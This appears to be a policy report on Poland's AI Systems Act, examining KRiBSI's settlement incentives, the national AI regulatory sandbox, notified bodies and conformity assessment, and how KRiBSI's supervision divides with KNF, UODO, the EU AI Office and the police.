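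KNF's experience gives the government some support. In Principle's *Settlements on the terms for extraordinary mitigation of sanctions imposed by KNF* reports that the regulator offered 29 settlements in nearly three years, only one of which involved a complete waiver. But these figures don't show how many breaches would otherwise have stayed hidden. KNF also deals constantly with the financial companies it supervises, so they have more reason to stay on good terms with their regulator than a shop that may never hear from KRiBSI again.

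The argument against settlements is that a company can treat a discounted fine as a business cost. *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) found that lower fines for cartel members that confess make enforcement more effective but also make breaking the law cheaper. In its model, the first effect outweighs the second when the authority has limited resources, as KRiBSI does. But cartel members also fear that a partner will confess first, whereas an employer that uses illegal software has less reason to fear exposure unless its supplier or an employee reports it.

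The incentive to self-report may be weak. In the 10 million złoty example, a company that gets the maximum discounts pays 1 million if it reports itself and 3 million if it waits and settles after KRiBSI catches it. Considering only the fine, reporting is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. At the minimum discounts, the company pays 7 million if it reports itself and 8 million if it settles later, so the chance would have to be above 87.5%. Few companies will think the risk is that high, because KRiBSI is so small.

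Self-reporting also carries legal risks. KRiBSI can refuse to settle, and the Act provides no appeal. If the talks fail, the Act clearly protects what the company added after its original report, but it is less clear that the Act protects the report itself. A company could also lose the larger discount if a complaint reached KRiBSI before its report did.

KRiBSI could fix much of this without a change in the law. It could publish guidelines that reserve discounts above, say, 40% for companies that report themselves. In the example, if a company that KRiBSI caught had to pay at least 6 million złoty and one that reported itself could count on paying 1 million, reporting would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught was above one in six. KRiBSI could also promise in the guidelines not to use a company's original report against it if the talks fail.

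## The regulatory sandbox

A company worried about fines can ask to test its system in a regulatory sandbox before selling it, under a plan agreed with KRiBSI. The Polish rules on sandboxes have applied since August 2026, but there is no sign that KRiBSI had opened one by early December.

### What a participant gets

Under Article 91 of the text on the Sejm's website, KRiBSI can offer a participant help in meeting the EU AI Act's requirements, leave to depart from some of them, or both. The departures can cover fourteen items, all from the rules on high-risk systems:

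- risk-management records, technical documentation, instructions for use and the storage of documents
- the training, validation and test data
- the automatic recording of events and the storage of those logs
- the quality-management system and monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment, the EU declaration of conformity, the CE mark, the provider's details on the product and registration in the EU database

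The list does not include human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity or the reporting of serious incidents. It also leaves out the banned practices and the transparency duties, so a call centre cannot use the sandbox to test emotion recognition on its staff.

One item on the Polish list, Article 10(5) of the EU regulation, is already out of date. It let developers process sensitive personal data, such as health data, to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. According to the recitals by the European Parliament and the Council, the legal basis for this is now a new Article 4a, which the Polish list does not mention. KRiBSI therefore cannot relax those conditions.

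The sandbox is open to providers, deployers, and manufacturers that sell AI in their products under their own name. Importers and distributors cannot take part. The Polish law allows a wider range of participants than the EU rules, which were written mainly for providers.

### How KRiBSI chooses participants

KRiBSI runs a competition and announces it in its section of the Public Information Bulletin. The announcement must include the subject, the deadline, the required documents, the criteria and the date of the results. Each applicant submits a project plan with:

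- a testing schedule and the project's aims
- the EU requirements that will apply to the system during testing
- rules on personal data and procedures for managing risk
- conditions for any tests in the real world

A competition team appointed by KRiBSI scores and ranks the applications. KRiBSI approves the ranking and publishes it with the team's minutes. Article 95 does not require KRiBSI to remove trade secrets from the minutes before publishing them, so applicants should mark anything confidential.

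The Act limits the total number of people and organisations that the projects can affect at any one time, but not the number of projects. KRiBSI sets the limit based on its own capacity, the expected interest and the expected benefit to innovation. The Act does not require it to consider how badly a faulty system could hurt those people, although this should matter more than how many companies want to join.

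KRiBSI admits the highest-ranked applicants until the limit is used up. Suppose the limit is 10,000 people and the top three projects would affect 8,000, 5,000 and 1,000. After the first project, only 2,000 places remain, which is too few for the second, and the Act does not specify whether KRiBSI may skip it and admit the third. But KRiBSI also sets a limit for each project, so it could cut the second to 2,000 people. A city that wants to test a chatbot on all its residents might have to start with one district.

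Companies with no office or branch in the EU get places only after everyone else on the list. Companies from other member states compete on the same terms as Polish ones (*Polsko jako první v EU spouští „pískoviště“ pro AI*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, 2026).

An applicant can appeal within seven days after the ranking is published. A different team considers the appeal, including any new facts, and KRiBSI must decide within seven days after the appeal period ends. A successful appeal could push another applicant off the list, and the Act doesn't clearly give that applicant a second chance to appeal.

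### Supervision during the test

A sandbox lasts 6 to 12 months, and the Act has no provision for extending it. The EU regulation does let authorities extend a project's participation, and a hospital that needs to follow patients for more than a year may ask KRiBSI to rely on that provision.

Participants must tell users, and anyone else the project affects or could affect, that it is part of a sandbox and on what terms. They must also publish this on their websites, report changes in their circumstances and send KRiBSI an annual report. Because the programme cannot last more than a year, each participant will probably file only one report, at the end.

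UODO, the data protection authority, can tell KRiBSI or the participants what it expects when a project uses personal data. Following this advice could protect participants from data protection fines. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, if another authority actively helped supervise a project and advised on compliance with its own rules, a participant that followed the advice in good faith cannot be fined under those rules either.

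KRiBSI may inspect participants to check that they are meeting the conditions of their admission. If it finds a breach, it demands that the participant fix the breach and allows at least 30 days from receipt of the demand. If the participant does not comply, KRiBSI passes a resolution to exclude it, which takes effect 14 days after delivery.

KRiBSI can act quickly if a system is dangerous. Article 57 of the EU AI Act allows an authority to suspend testing, temporarily or permanently, if nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk. KRiBSI could also use its urgent procedure to order a participant to stop using a system within a week.

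### The final report and the opinion

When a project ends, KRiBSI evaluates it and prepares a final report and a confirmation of participation. The confirmation does not certify that the system is legal or safe. But under the EU regulation, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk systems, must take the final report into account in the participant's favour. This is meant to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

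The participant then has 90 days to ask for an individual opinion on the system. KRiBSI must issue it free of charge within 14 days, instead of the usual 30 or 60. According to the Czech site, the opinion is the most valuable result of the process because it binds KRiBSI.

If KRiBSI misses the 14-day deadline for the faster opinion, the participant's own view does not become the official answer, although a missed deadline has that effect in an ordinary case. The usual 30-day wait between applications and the limit of one issue per application still apply, so a participant could ask at most three questions in the 90 days, assuming that the Act allows more than one free application.

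### What it costs

Micro, small and medium-sized businesses take part free of charge. Article 93 caps the fee for local governments at twice the monthly minimum wage and the fee for everyone else at four times that wage. The monthly minimum wage for 2026 is 4,806 złoty before tax.

| Participant | Highest possible fee | Amount in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Micro, small or medium-sized business | None | 0 złoty |
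| Local government | Twice the minimum wage | 9,612 złoty |
| Anyone else | Four times the minimum wage | 19,224 złoty |

The last row includes universities and ministries as well as large companies, so a public university could pay twice as much as a city. netTG.pl's *AI pod kontrolą i z zielonym światłem dla biznesu* lists technical support for participants and lower fees for local government among the changes made in parliament.

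These amounts are maximums, and the minister for digital affairs sets the actual fees by regulation. A draft of the regulation existed by 8 September, according to *Piaskownica regulacyjna* (Biskupski, 2026), but it is unclear whether the minister has issued the final version. The maximums rise with the minimum wage, which normally changes each January.

The highest fee, about €4,500, would hardly deter a large company. Staff time will cost much more, since someone has to write the plan, run the tests and answer KRiBSI's questions for at least six months. A start-up with four employees pays no fee, but the staff time may still be a serious expense.

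### Can KRiBSI suspend duties set by the EU?

Deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski said in Forsal.pl's *Nowe przepisy o sztucznej inteligencji podpisane* that some provisions can be switched off in a sandbox. The Polish Act provides for this, but it is doubtful that the EU AI Act allows it.

Under Article 57 of the EU regulation, a provider or future provider that keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the regulation. It must still comply and is still liable for damage, so a patient can sue if a diagnostic system in the sandbox misses a tumour.

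This protection seems not to cover deployers, because the EU rule mentions only providers and future providers. A hospital that tests another company's system could argue that KRiBSI cannot fairly punish it for following a plan KRiBSI approved. The argument is good, but the hospital would be safer if the Polish Act explicitly extended the protection to deployers.

Article 57 also requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation, "within the limits of the relevant law". KRiBSI could rely on this to be flexible about how a participant meets a requirement, for example by accepting short technical documentation for an early prototype, but the wording probably does not allow it to waive the requirement.

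Other parts of the regulation support the same reading. Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to let a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. Article 59 relaxes the rules on reusing personal data inside a sandbox, under strict conditions. EU legislators evidently wrote exceptions where they intended them, and they included none for the fourteen items on the Polish list.

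The European Commission's implementing rules cannot fill this gap. Article 58 lets the Commission specify how sandboxes choose, supervise and release participants. Under the EU treaties, however, an implementing act may only add detail to a law, so it cannot give KRiBSI a power to suspend duties when the regulation does not provide one.

The best defence of the Polish provision is that it often doesn't change what the law requires. The EU AI Act does not cover testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Real-world tests in a sandbox do not count as placing a system on the market if they meet the EU conditions. A prototype therefore doesn't need a CE mark or a declaration of conformity, and KRiBSI's permission would only confirm this.

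A departure would cause a problem if KRiBSI used it to let a company sell an unassessed system to ordinary customers. A Polish court would probably disregard the departure, and a German authority could do the same. The European Commission would also find out quickly, because KRiBSI must notify it within seven days of agreeing to a departure.

Sandbox participants have very little to depart from for now, because the first high-risk requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027. If a sandbox for recruitment tools opened in January 2027 and ran for the full 12 months, its participants would need the departures for about a month at most, so help with the requirements will be far more useful to them.

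The government's explanatory statement, on the Sejm's website, lists the chapters of the EU AI Act that the bill implements. The list omits Chapter VI, which contains the sandbox rules, so the statement is of limited help with the sandbox's legal basis. The omission was probably an oversight, because the list also leaves out the chapter on penalties.

### The deadline and the ministry's promise

The EU AI Act originally required each country to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026, and TVN24 still gave that date when it reported on the bill. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to volny.centrum.cz. Poland therefore has about eight months left under EU law.

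The sandbox is late by the ministry's own timetable. XYZ's *Kolejne ramy prawne dla AI* reports that on 27 July Standerski promised a sandbox within three to four months, or by 27 November at the latest. He said the ministry would skip the pilot stage and immediately offer companies a full package of support. In May he had told Rzeczpospolita, in the interview *Wiceminister cyfryzacji* (2026), that Poland would not wait for the EU.

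Standerski also said that the sandbox would be the first of its format in the EU. It would not be the first AI sandbox of any kind, because Spain's government had already chosen twelve high-risk systems for one in April 2025.

On 10 August, the Digital Poland Projects Centre, a state agency that funds digital projects, invited bids to build a sandbox portal and a secure testing environment, according to Do Rzeczy's *Polska piaskownica AI. Ogłoszono nabór* (2026). The budget is 35 million złoty, almost one and a half times what the state may spend on the whole Act in 2027.

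The portal will have two tracks. On the regulatory track, companies and public bodies that develop AI, especially high-risk systems, will get expert help with the EU AI Act. The technological track is only for central and local government. Offices will be able to test AI on infrastructure run by the computing centres Cyfronet and PCSS, without buying computers or endangering the systems they already use. They will also have access to Polish language models and ready-made tools such as chatbots.

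Start-ups therefore cannot use the track with the most concrete technical benefits. The Act lets KRiBSI provide technology to any participant, but the minister decides whether to supply it.

KRiBSI could begin before the portal is finished by publishing a competition notice, accepting applications by e-mail and running a small sandbox with five or six projects. This would be reasonable for such a small team.

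### Does a sandbox save time?

The ministry's main argument is legal certainty. Standerski said in Rzeczpospolita's *Polska tworzy urząd do nadzoru nad AI* that he wanted companies, public bodies and researchers not to be afraid of using AI. He thinks EU regulation holds back the technology's development too much. In the same article, the lawyer Małgorzata Wilińska called sandboxes a space for testing systems without the risk of breaking the law. That slightly overstates the protection, since a participant can still breach the plan or harm someone.

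Standerski also told XYZ that buyers would be able to see that a system was safe and tested. That claim deserves caution because KRiBSI will have watched the system for a few months with a limited number of users, and the provider may change it as soon as the test ends.

The clearest objection is that a sandbox takes a long time. Take the Kraków company from the chapter on opinions, which wants to launch its recruitment tool in January 2028. If KRiBSI published a ranking on 1 March 2027, the process might look like this:

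| Step | Six-month sandbox | Twelve-month sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Last day to appeal against the ranking | 8 March 2027 | 8 March 2027 |
| Last day for KRiBSI to decide appeals | 15 March 2027 | 15 March 2027 |
| Testing begins | 16 March 2027 | 16 March 2027 |
| Testing ends | 16 September 2027 | 16 March 2028 |
| KRiBSI confirms participation, and the company asks for an opinion | 30 September 2027 | 30 March 2028 |
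| Deadline for the opinion | 14 October 2027 | 13 April 2028 |

The six-month version leaves the company less than three months to make changes before the launch, and the twelve-month version ends after the launch. An ordinary opinion is much quicker, so a company with a single legal question has no reason to enter a sandbox. A sandbox makes more sense for a company that doesn't yet know which questions to ask, or that needs to test on real people under supervision.

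Evidence from other sandboxes is encouraging on fundraising but more limited on speed. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) found that young financial technology companies that entered the British financial regulator's sandbox saw their chance of raising any capital rise by half, and afterwards raised 15% more capital than companies that did not enter. Investors seem to have treated admission as a sign of quality.

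A Polish start-up might get a similar benefit from a high place in KRiBSI's ranking. But the British regulator could waive many of its own rules for participants, while KRiBSI mostly enforces EU rules. Extra capital also doesn't prove that a product reached customers sooner.

Norway is a closer comparison. Its data protection authority runs an AI sandbox that gives guidance but no exemptions. The welfare agency NAV brought the sandbox a tool for predicting how long a person's sick leave would last. The project concluded that NAV could probably use such a tool, but that its right to train the tool on people's data was uncertain. The sandbox revealed this serious legal problem before NAV relied on the tool, though it did not speed up the tool's development.

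Spain used its sandbox partly to write practical guides to the high-risk requirements, which any company can read. If KRiBSI did the same, many companies outside the sandbox would benefit too, which matters in Poland because few are likely to apply. In a survey of companies on gov.pl, 86% had heard of the EU AI Act, but 45% had never heard of regulatory sandboxes and only 17% said they knew them well. The survey also found that smaller businesses had more difficulty getting reliable information. The first applicants may therefore be companies that have good lawyers and need the least help.

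That would also make the results hard to judge, because such companies might have succeeded anyway. KRiBSI's published ranking partly solves this, because after a few competitions researchers could compare projects just above the cutoff with those just below it and check which reached the market sooner. KRiBSI would only need to ask the unsuccessful applicants, a year or two later, what happened to their products.

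## Notified bodies and the division of work with other authorities

A company does not need KRiBSI's permission to sell a high-risk AI system in Poland. A report by the news agency PAP, published in Gazeta Prawna on the day Nawrocki signed the Act, listed issuing permits for high-risk systems among KRiBSI's tasks, but the seventeen tasks in Article 6 of the Dziennik Ustaw text do not include it. The EU AI Act does not create a general licence for these systems either. Once the high-risk requirements apply, most providers will check their own systems, and KRiBSI will usually see a system only after it is on sale.

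### How a high-risk system reaches the market

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the EU requirements. The type of system determines who carries out the assessment.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, lending, education and other Annex III fields except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
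| Biometric systems for the police or the immigration and asylum authorities | As above, but the market surveillance authority replaces the notified body |
| Annex I products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own EU law, often a notified body |

A provider that assesses its own recruitment program checks its quality-management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements and confirms that it designed the program as documented. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. If it later makes a substantial change to the program, it has to repeat the assessment.

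A notified body issues certificates that last up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for a product. Because the technical standards are late, the first companies to sell face recognition under the new rules may have to hire a notified body.

According to the omnibus text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer that may assess its own product by following standards, without a notified body, can still do so after adding AI to the product. To do so, it must also follow standards that cover all the high-risk AI requirements.

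Self-assessment is quick and cheap, but the provider judges its own work. An inspection by KRiBSI may therefore be the first time an outsider examines a hiring or lending system.

### What KRiBSI can approve

EU law does give market surveillance authorities a few limited powers of approval, which may explain PAP's mistake.

One of these powers comes from the exception in Article 46 of the EU AI Act. If a flood overwhelmed an emergency call centre, for example, KRiBSI could approve a provider's nearly finished system for ranking calls for use in Poland before its conformity assessment was complete. The approval would be temporary, and KRiBSI would first have to conclude that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The European Commission and the other member states would then have 15 days to object.

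In an urgent situation, the police and civil protection services can start using such a system and ask for approval afterwards. If KRiBSI refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. For medical devices and most other Annex I products, only the exceptions in the laws governing those products apply.

KRiBSI must also approve tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Under Article 60, the provider submits a testing plan, and the test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent.

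Under the EU rule, a testing plan counts as approved after 30 days without an answer, except in countries whose law doesn't provide for tacit approval. The AI Systems Act provides for tacit approval only for individual opinions, so a company that hears nothing about its testing plan should probably wait for an answer.

The omnibus extended these tests to medical devices and many other products. For cars, aircraft and machinery, a member state must first adopt its own testing framework and notify the European Commission. The Polish Act does not contain such a framework.

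It also sets no application procedure for any of these approvals and does not specify which court would hear an appeal against a refusal. KRiBSI could publish a procedure, but only parliament could assign appeals to a court.

### Becoming a notified body

Suppose a testing laboratory in Gdańsk wants to assess face-recognition systems. It must be independent of the providers it assesses, may not advise them, and needs liability insurance and enough expertise of its own. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Polish Act, the process would be as follows:

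1. The Polish Centre for Accreditation checks the laboratory's competence under a programme that it draws up with the minister for digital affairs. It tells the minister about its decision within 14 days.
2. The minister authorises the laboratory under a 2016 law on conformity assessment.
3. The laboratory applies to the minister electronically for notification. It states which systems it wants to assess and gives the date, number and period of validity of its accreditation.
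4. The minister notifies the European Commission and the other member states, using EU codes for the types of system.
5. If nobody objects within two weeks, the laboratory can start work as a notified body.

EU law also lets an organisation without accreditation prove its competence with other documents, in which case the period for objections is two months. Applying without accreditation may be difficult in Poland because the application must include accreditation details.

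The minister's role creates a possible conflict of interest. NASK, an institute that answers to the minister, has relevant expertise. If it applied to become a notified body, the minister would decide whether it was independent and competent enough. The EU AI Act requires notifying authorities to avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies they assess, so NASK would be a poor candidate unless someone else made the decision.

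Article 90 has a similar weakness because the same minister decides what staff and resources the notifying authority needs, checks each year whether it has them, and must fix any shortage. The arrangement for KRiBSI's own resources is slightly better because the chair, not the minister, does the checking.

Organisations that assess medical devices have a separate route through the office that registers medicines, medical devices and biocides. The office already handles notifications under the EU's medical device laws, and Article 122 extends this work to devices that contain or consist of AI. This is consistent with the omnibus, which lets an organisation file a single application under both sets of rules if the product law provides for one. The general route opened on 11 August 2026 and the medical route on 28 October.

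The omnibus also lets existing notified bodies for products assess the AI requirements for now, if earlier checks covered their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the EU AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the omnibus's recitals, this power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the requirements for these products begin, but the article itself sets only a deadline for applying. A body that wants to avoid a dispute should try to obtain its designation before the deadline.

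It is unclear whether Poland had notified any organisation under the EU AI Act by early December 2026. A delay would do little harm for now, since no system needs a certificate under the high-risk rules until December 2027. Polish providers can also use notified bodies from other member states, though an assessment in another language may cost them more.

### Who acts when several regulators have a claim

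Article 20 of the Polish Act lists the authorities with which KRiBSI must cooperate. The most important are:

| Authority | Subject of cooperation |
|---|---|
| KNF | AI directly connected with financial services |
| UOKiK, other product authorities and customs | AI in products such as toys and lifts |
| UODO | Personal data, especially in sandboxes |
| KRRiT | AI-generated images, sound and video from media services and video-sharing platforms |
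| Medicines and medical devices office | Medical devices |
| Prosecutor General | AI used to prosecute offenders |
| Government cybersecurity representative and national response teams | Security incidents |
| Patent Office | Intellectual property |

Article 20 does not specify who leads a joint case, how quickly an authority must answer KRiBSI or what happens if they disagree. These gaps could cause problems in finance and product safety. Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act, the authority that already supervises a bank or a product normally enforces the rules for its high-risk AI too. A member state can choose a different authority if it ensures coordination between them. Poland chose KRiBSI, so its cooperation rules must ensure that coordination.

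The rules on sharing information are strongest for KNF. Article 121 requires KNF and KRiBSI to exchange the information and documents they need for their work, including material protected by other laws. UODO's own statute gained only one sentence, which says its president cooperates with KRiBSI. UODO officials who want confidential material from KRiBSI's files will therefore have to rely on more general rules.

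A single case may need both authorities. If a broadcaster airs an unlabelled deepfake of a politician, KRiBSI can enforce the duty to disclose it, while KRRiT applies the broadcasting law. Neither has to wait for the other, but if the two spoke early on, the broadcaster would not have to answer the same questions twice.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights have a stronger position under Article 77 of the EU AI Act. The Polish Act doesn't specify which bodies KRiBSI's chair should list, but the Ombudsman, the commissioner for children, the labour inspectorate and UODO are obvious candidates. Listed bodies can attend the commission's sittings without a vote and request inspections and infringement proceedings, so a place on the list would partly make up for UODO's lack of a seat on the commission.

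Listed bodies can also obtain the documents that companies must keep under the EU AI Act. According to the omnibus's recitals, these bodies request the documents from KRiBSI, which must respond without undue delay, but keep any power to ask companies directly. If the documents are not enough to show whether a high-risk system breached someone's rights, the bodies can ask KRiBSI to organise a technical test. This would strengthen KRiBSI's case if a company argued that Polish law did not allow KRiBSI's inspectors to run one.

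### An example: a bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank in Wrocław develops its own system for scoring loan applicants and launches it in January 2028. The bank is both the provider and the deployer. Credit scoring is in Annex III, so it assesses the system itself and needs neither a permit nor a notified body.

A customer whose application the system rejects suspects that it penalises people who live in certain districts. Several authorities may be interested:

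| Question | Authority |
|---|---|
| Did the bank use suitable data, and can a human oversee the system? | KRiBSI |
| Does the bank manage its lending risks properly? | KNF |
| Could the bank lawfully use the customer's data and leave the decision to a machine? | UODO |
| Did the bank mislead its customers? | UOKiK |

The overlap with data protection is large. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on it. UODO and KRiBSI could therefore both ask how much influence the lender's employees have over the lending decision.

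ZPF (2026), an association of more than 110 financial companies, asked for the law to clarify which authority is responsible for what and how KRiBSI will work with existing regulators. It pointed out that its members already follow detailed rules on risk management, data protection and the assessment of borrowers. They use AI for many purposes, including credit scoring, fraud prevention, customer service and debt management. Not all of these uses will be high-risk, since Annex III excludes the detection of financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring.

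In May 2026, before the Sejm's final vote on the bill, ZPF's president, Marcin Czugan, said the association had managed to settle the framework for cooperation "in many aspects". The Act partly supports this, because KNF nominates a KRiBSI member and the two authorities must share information. But it does not require them to inspect a bank together or to accept each other's findings.

EU law reduces the duplication more directly. A bank meets most of the EU AI Act's quality-management duty by following the financial rules on internal governance. It can also store its AI documentation and logs with the records it already keeps for KNF. It still needs separate arrangements for AI risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents.

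The possibility of two fines is harder to remove. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed two authorities to punish a company for the same conduct under different laws if the company could foresee this, the authorities coordinated closely and the total penalty was proportionate. A bank could therefore use poor coordination to challenge the later fine, so KRiBSI also benefits from cooperating well. KRiBSI and KNF would be wise to agree before December 2027 on who inspects first and which documents they will share.

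### Models and systems supervised from Brussels

Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, but Article 1 of the Polish Act includes these models in the Act's system of supervision to the extent that the EU regulation covers them. Under Article 6, KRiBSI must cooperate with the models' providers. Its annual report must also analyse how such models are developing in Poland and what risks they create.

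These provisions let KRiBSI study models and talk to their developers, but they probably do not let it fine a company, even a Polish one, for poor model documentation. A court would have to give priority to the EU regulation.

The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, this power has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also covers AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as such.

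| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A chatbot sold by the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| An image generator built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| A Polish start-up's recruitment tool that uses an unrelated company's model | KRiBSI |
| A Polish employer that uses a model developer's own system to read its employees' moods | KRiBSI for the employer, AI Office for the developer |
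| A bank's scoring system built on the bank's own model | KRiBSI |

The bank remains under KRiBSI because the omnibus makes exceptions for several kinds of systems built on their provider's own model. The exceptions also cover Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police and border authorities.

This division affects KRiBSI's first inspection topics. KRiBSI can act against a small company that sells an "undressing" app built on someone else's model. If people make the same kind of images with a generator built into a very large platform, only the AI Office can act against the platform, though KRiBSI may still be able to pursue a business that uses the generator for this purpose.

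If KRiBSI suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request that names the company, describes the facts and identifies the rules at issue. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. That is slow for someone whose fake intimate images are spreading online, so a victim would do better to go to the police and the platform as well. People can also complain directly to the AI Office.

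In these cases, KRiBSI must help the AI Office with inspections in Poland if necessary, and the AI Office must notify KRiBSI before banning a system from the Polish market.

### The police and the special services

KRiBSI's general powers cover the police, but it might not be allowed to supervise their high-risk systems. Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act sets a stricter standard than Article 70 for supervisors of systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and elections. The supervisor must be a data protection authority or meet the same conditions as an authority that supervises police data. Those conditions include its own staff and a separate budget.

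KRiBSI has neither, so it probably fails this test. The same doubt applies to its role in assessing face recognition for the police, because EU law gives that role to the same authority. Poland has until December 2027 to fix this, and the simplest solution would be to make UODO responsible for these systems.

KRiBSI has no authority over the special services. The Act leaves control of their AI to the Prime Minister or the coordinating minister. It provides no inspection procedure, penalties or complaints route for this, and does not require the findings to be made public. The duty to report separately on the use of AI does not extend to the military services.

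The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security, so EU law does not require more for them. But the Internal Security Agency also investigates ordinary crimes. According to the regulation's recitals, a national-security system falls under the EU rules if someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. The EU rules could therefore apply if the agency used its face-recognition software to identify a suspected smuggler, but under the Polish Act the only person responsible for checking would be a member of the government.
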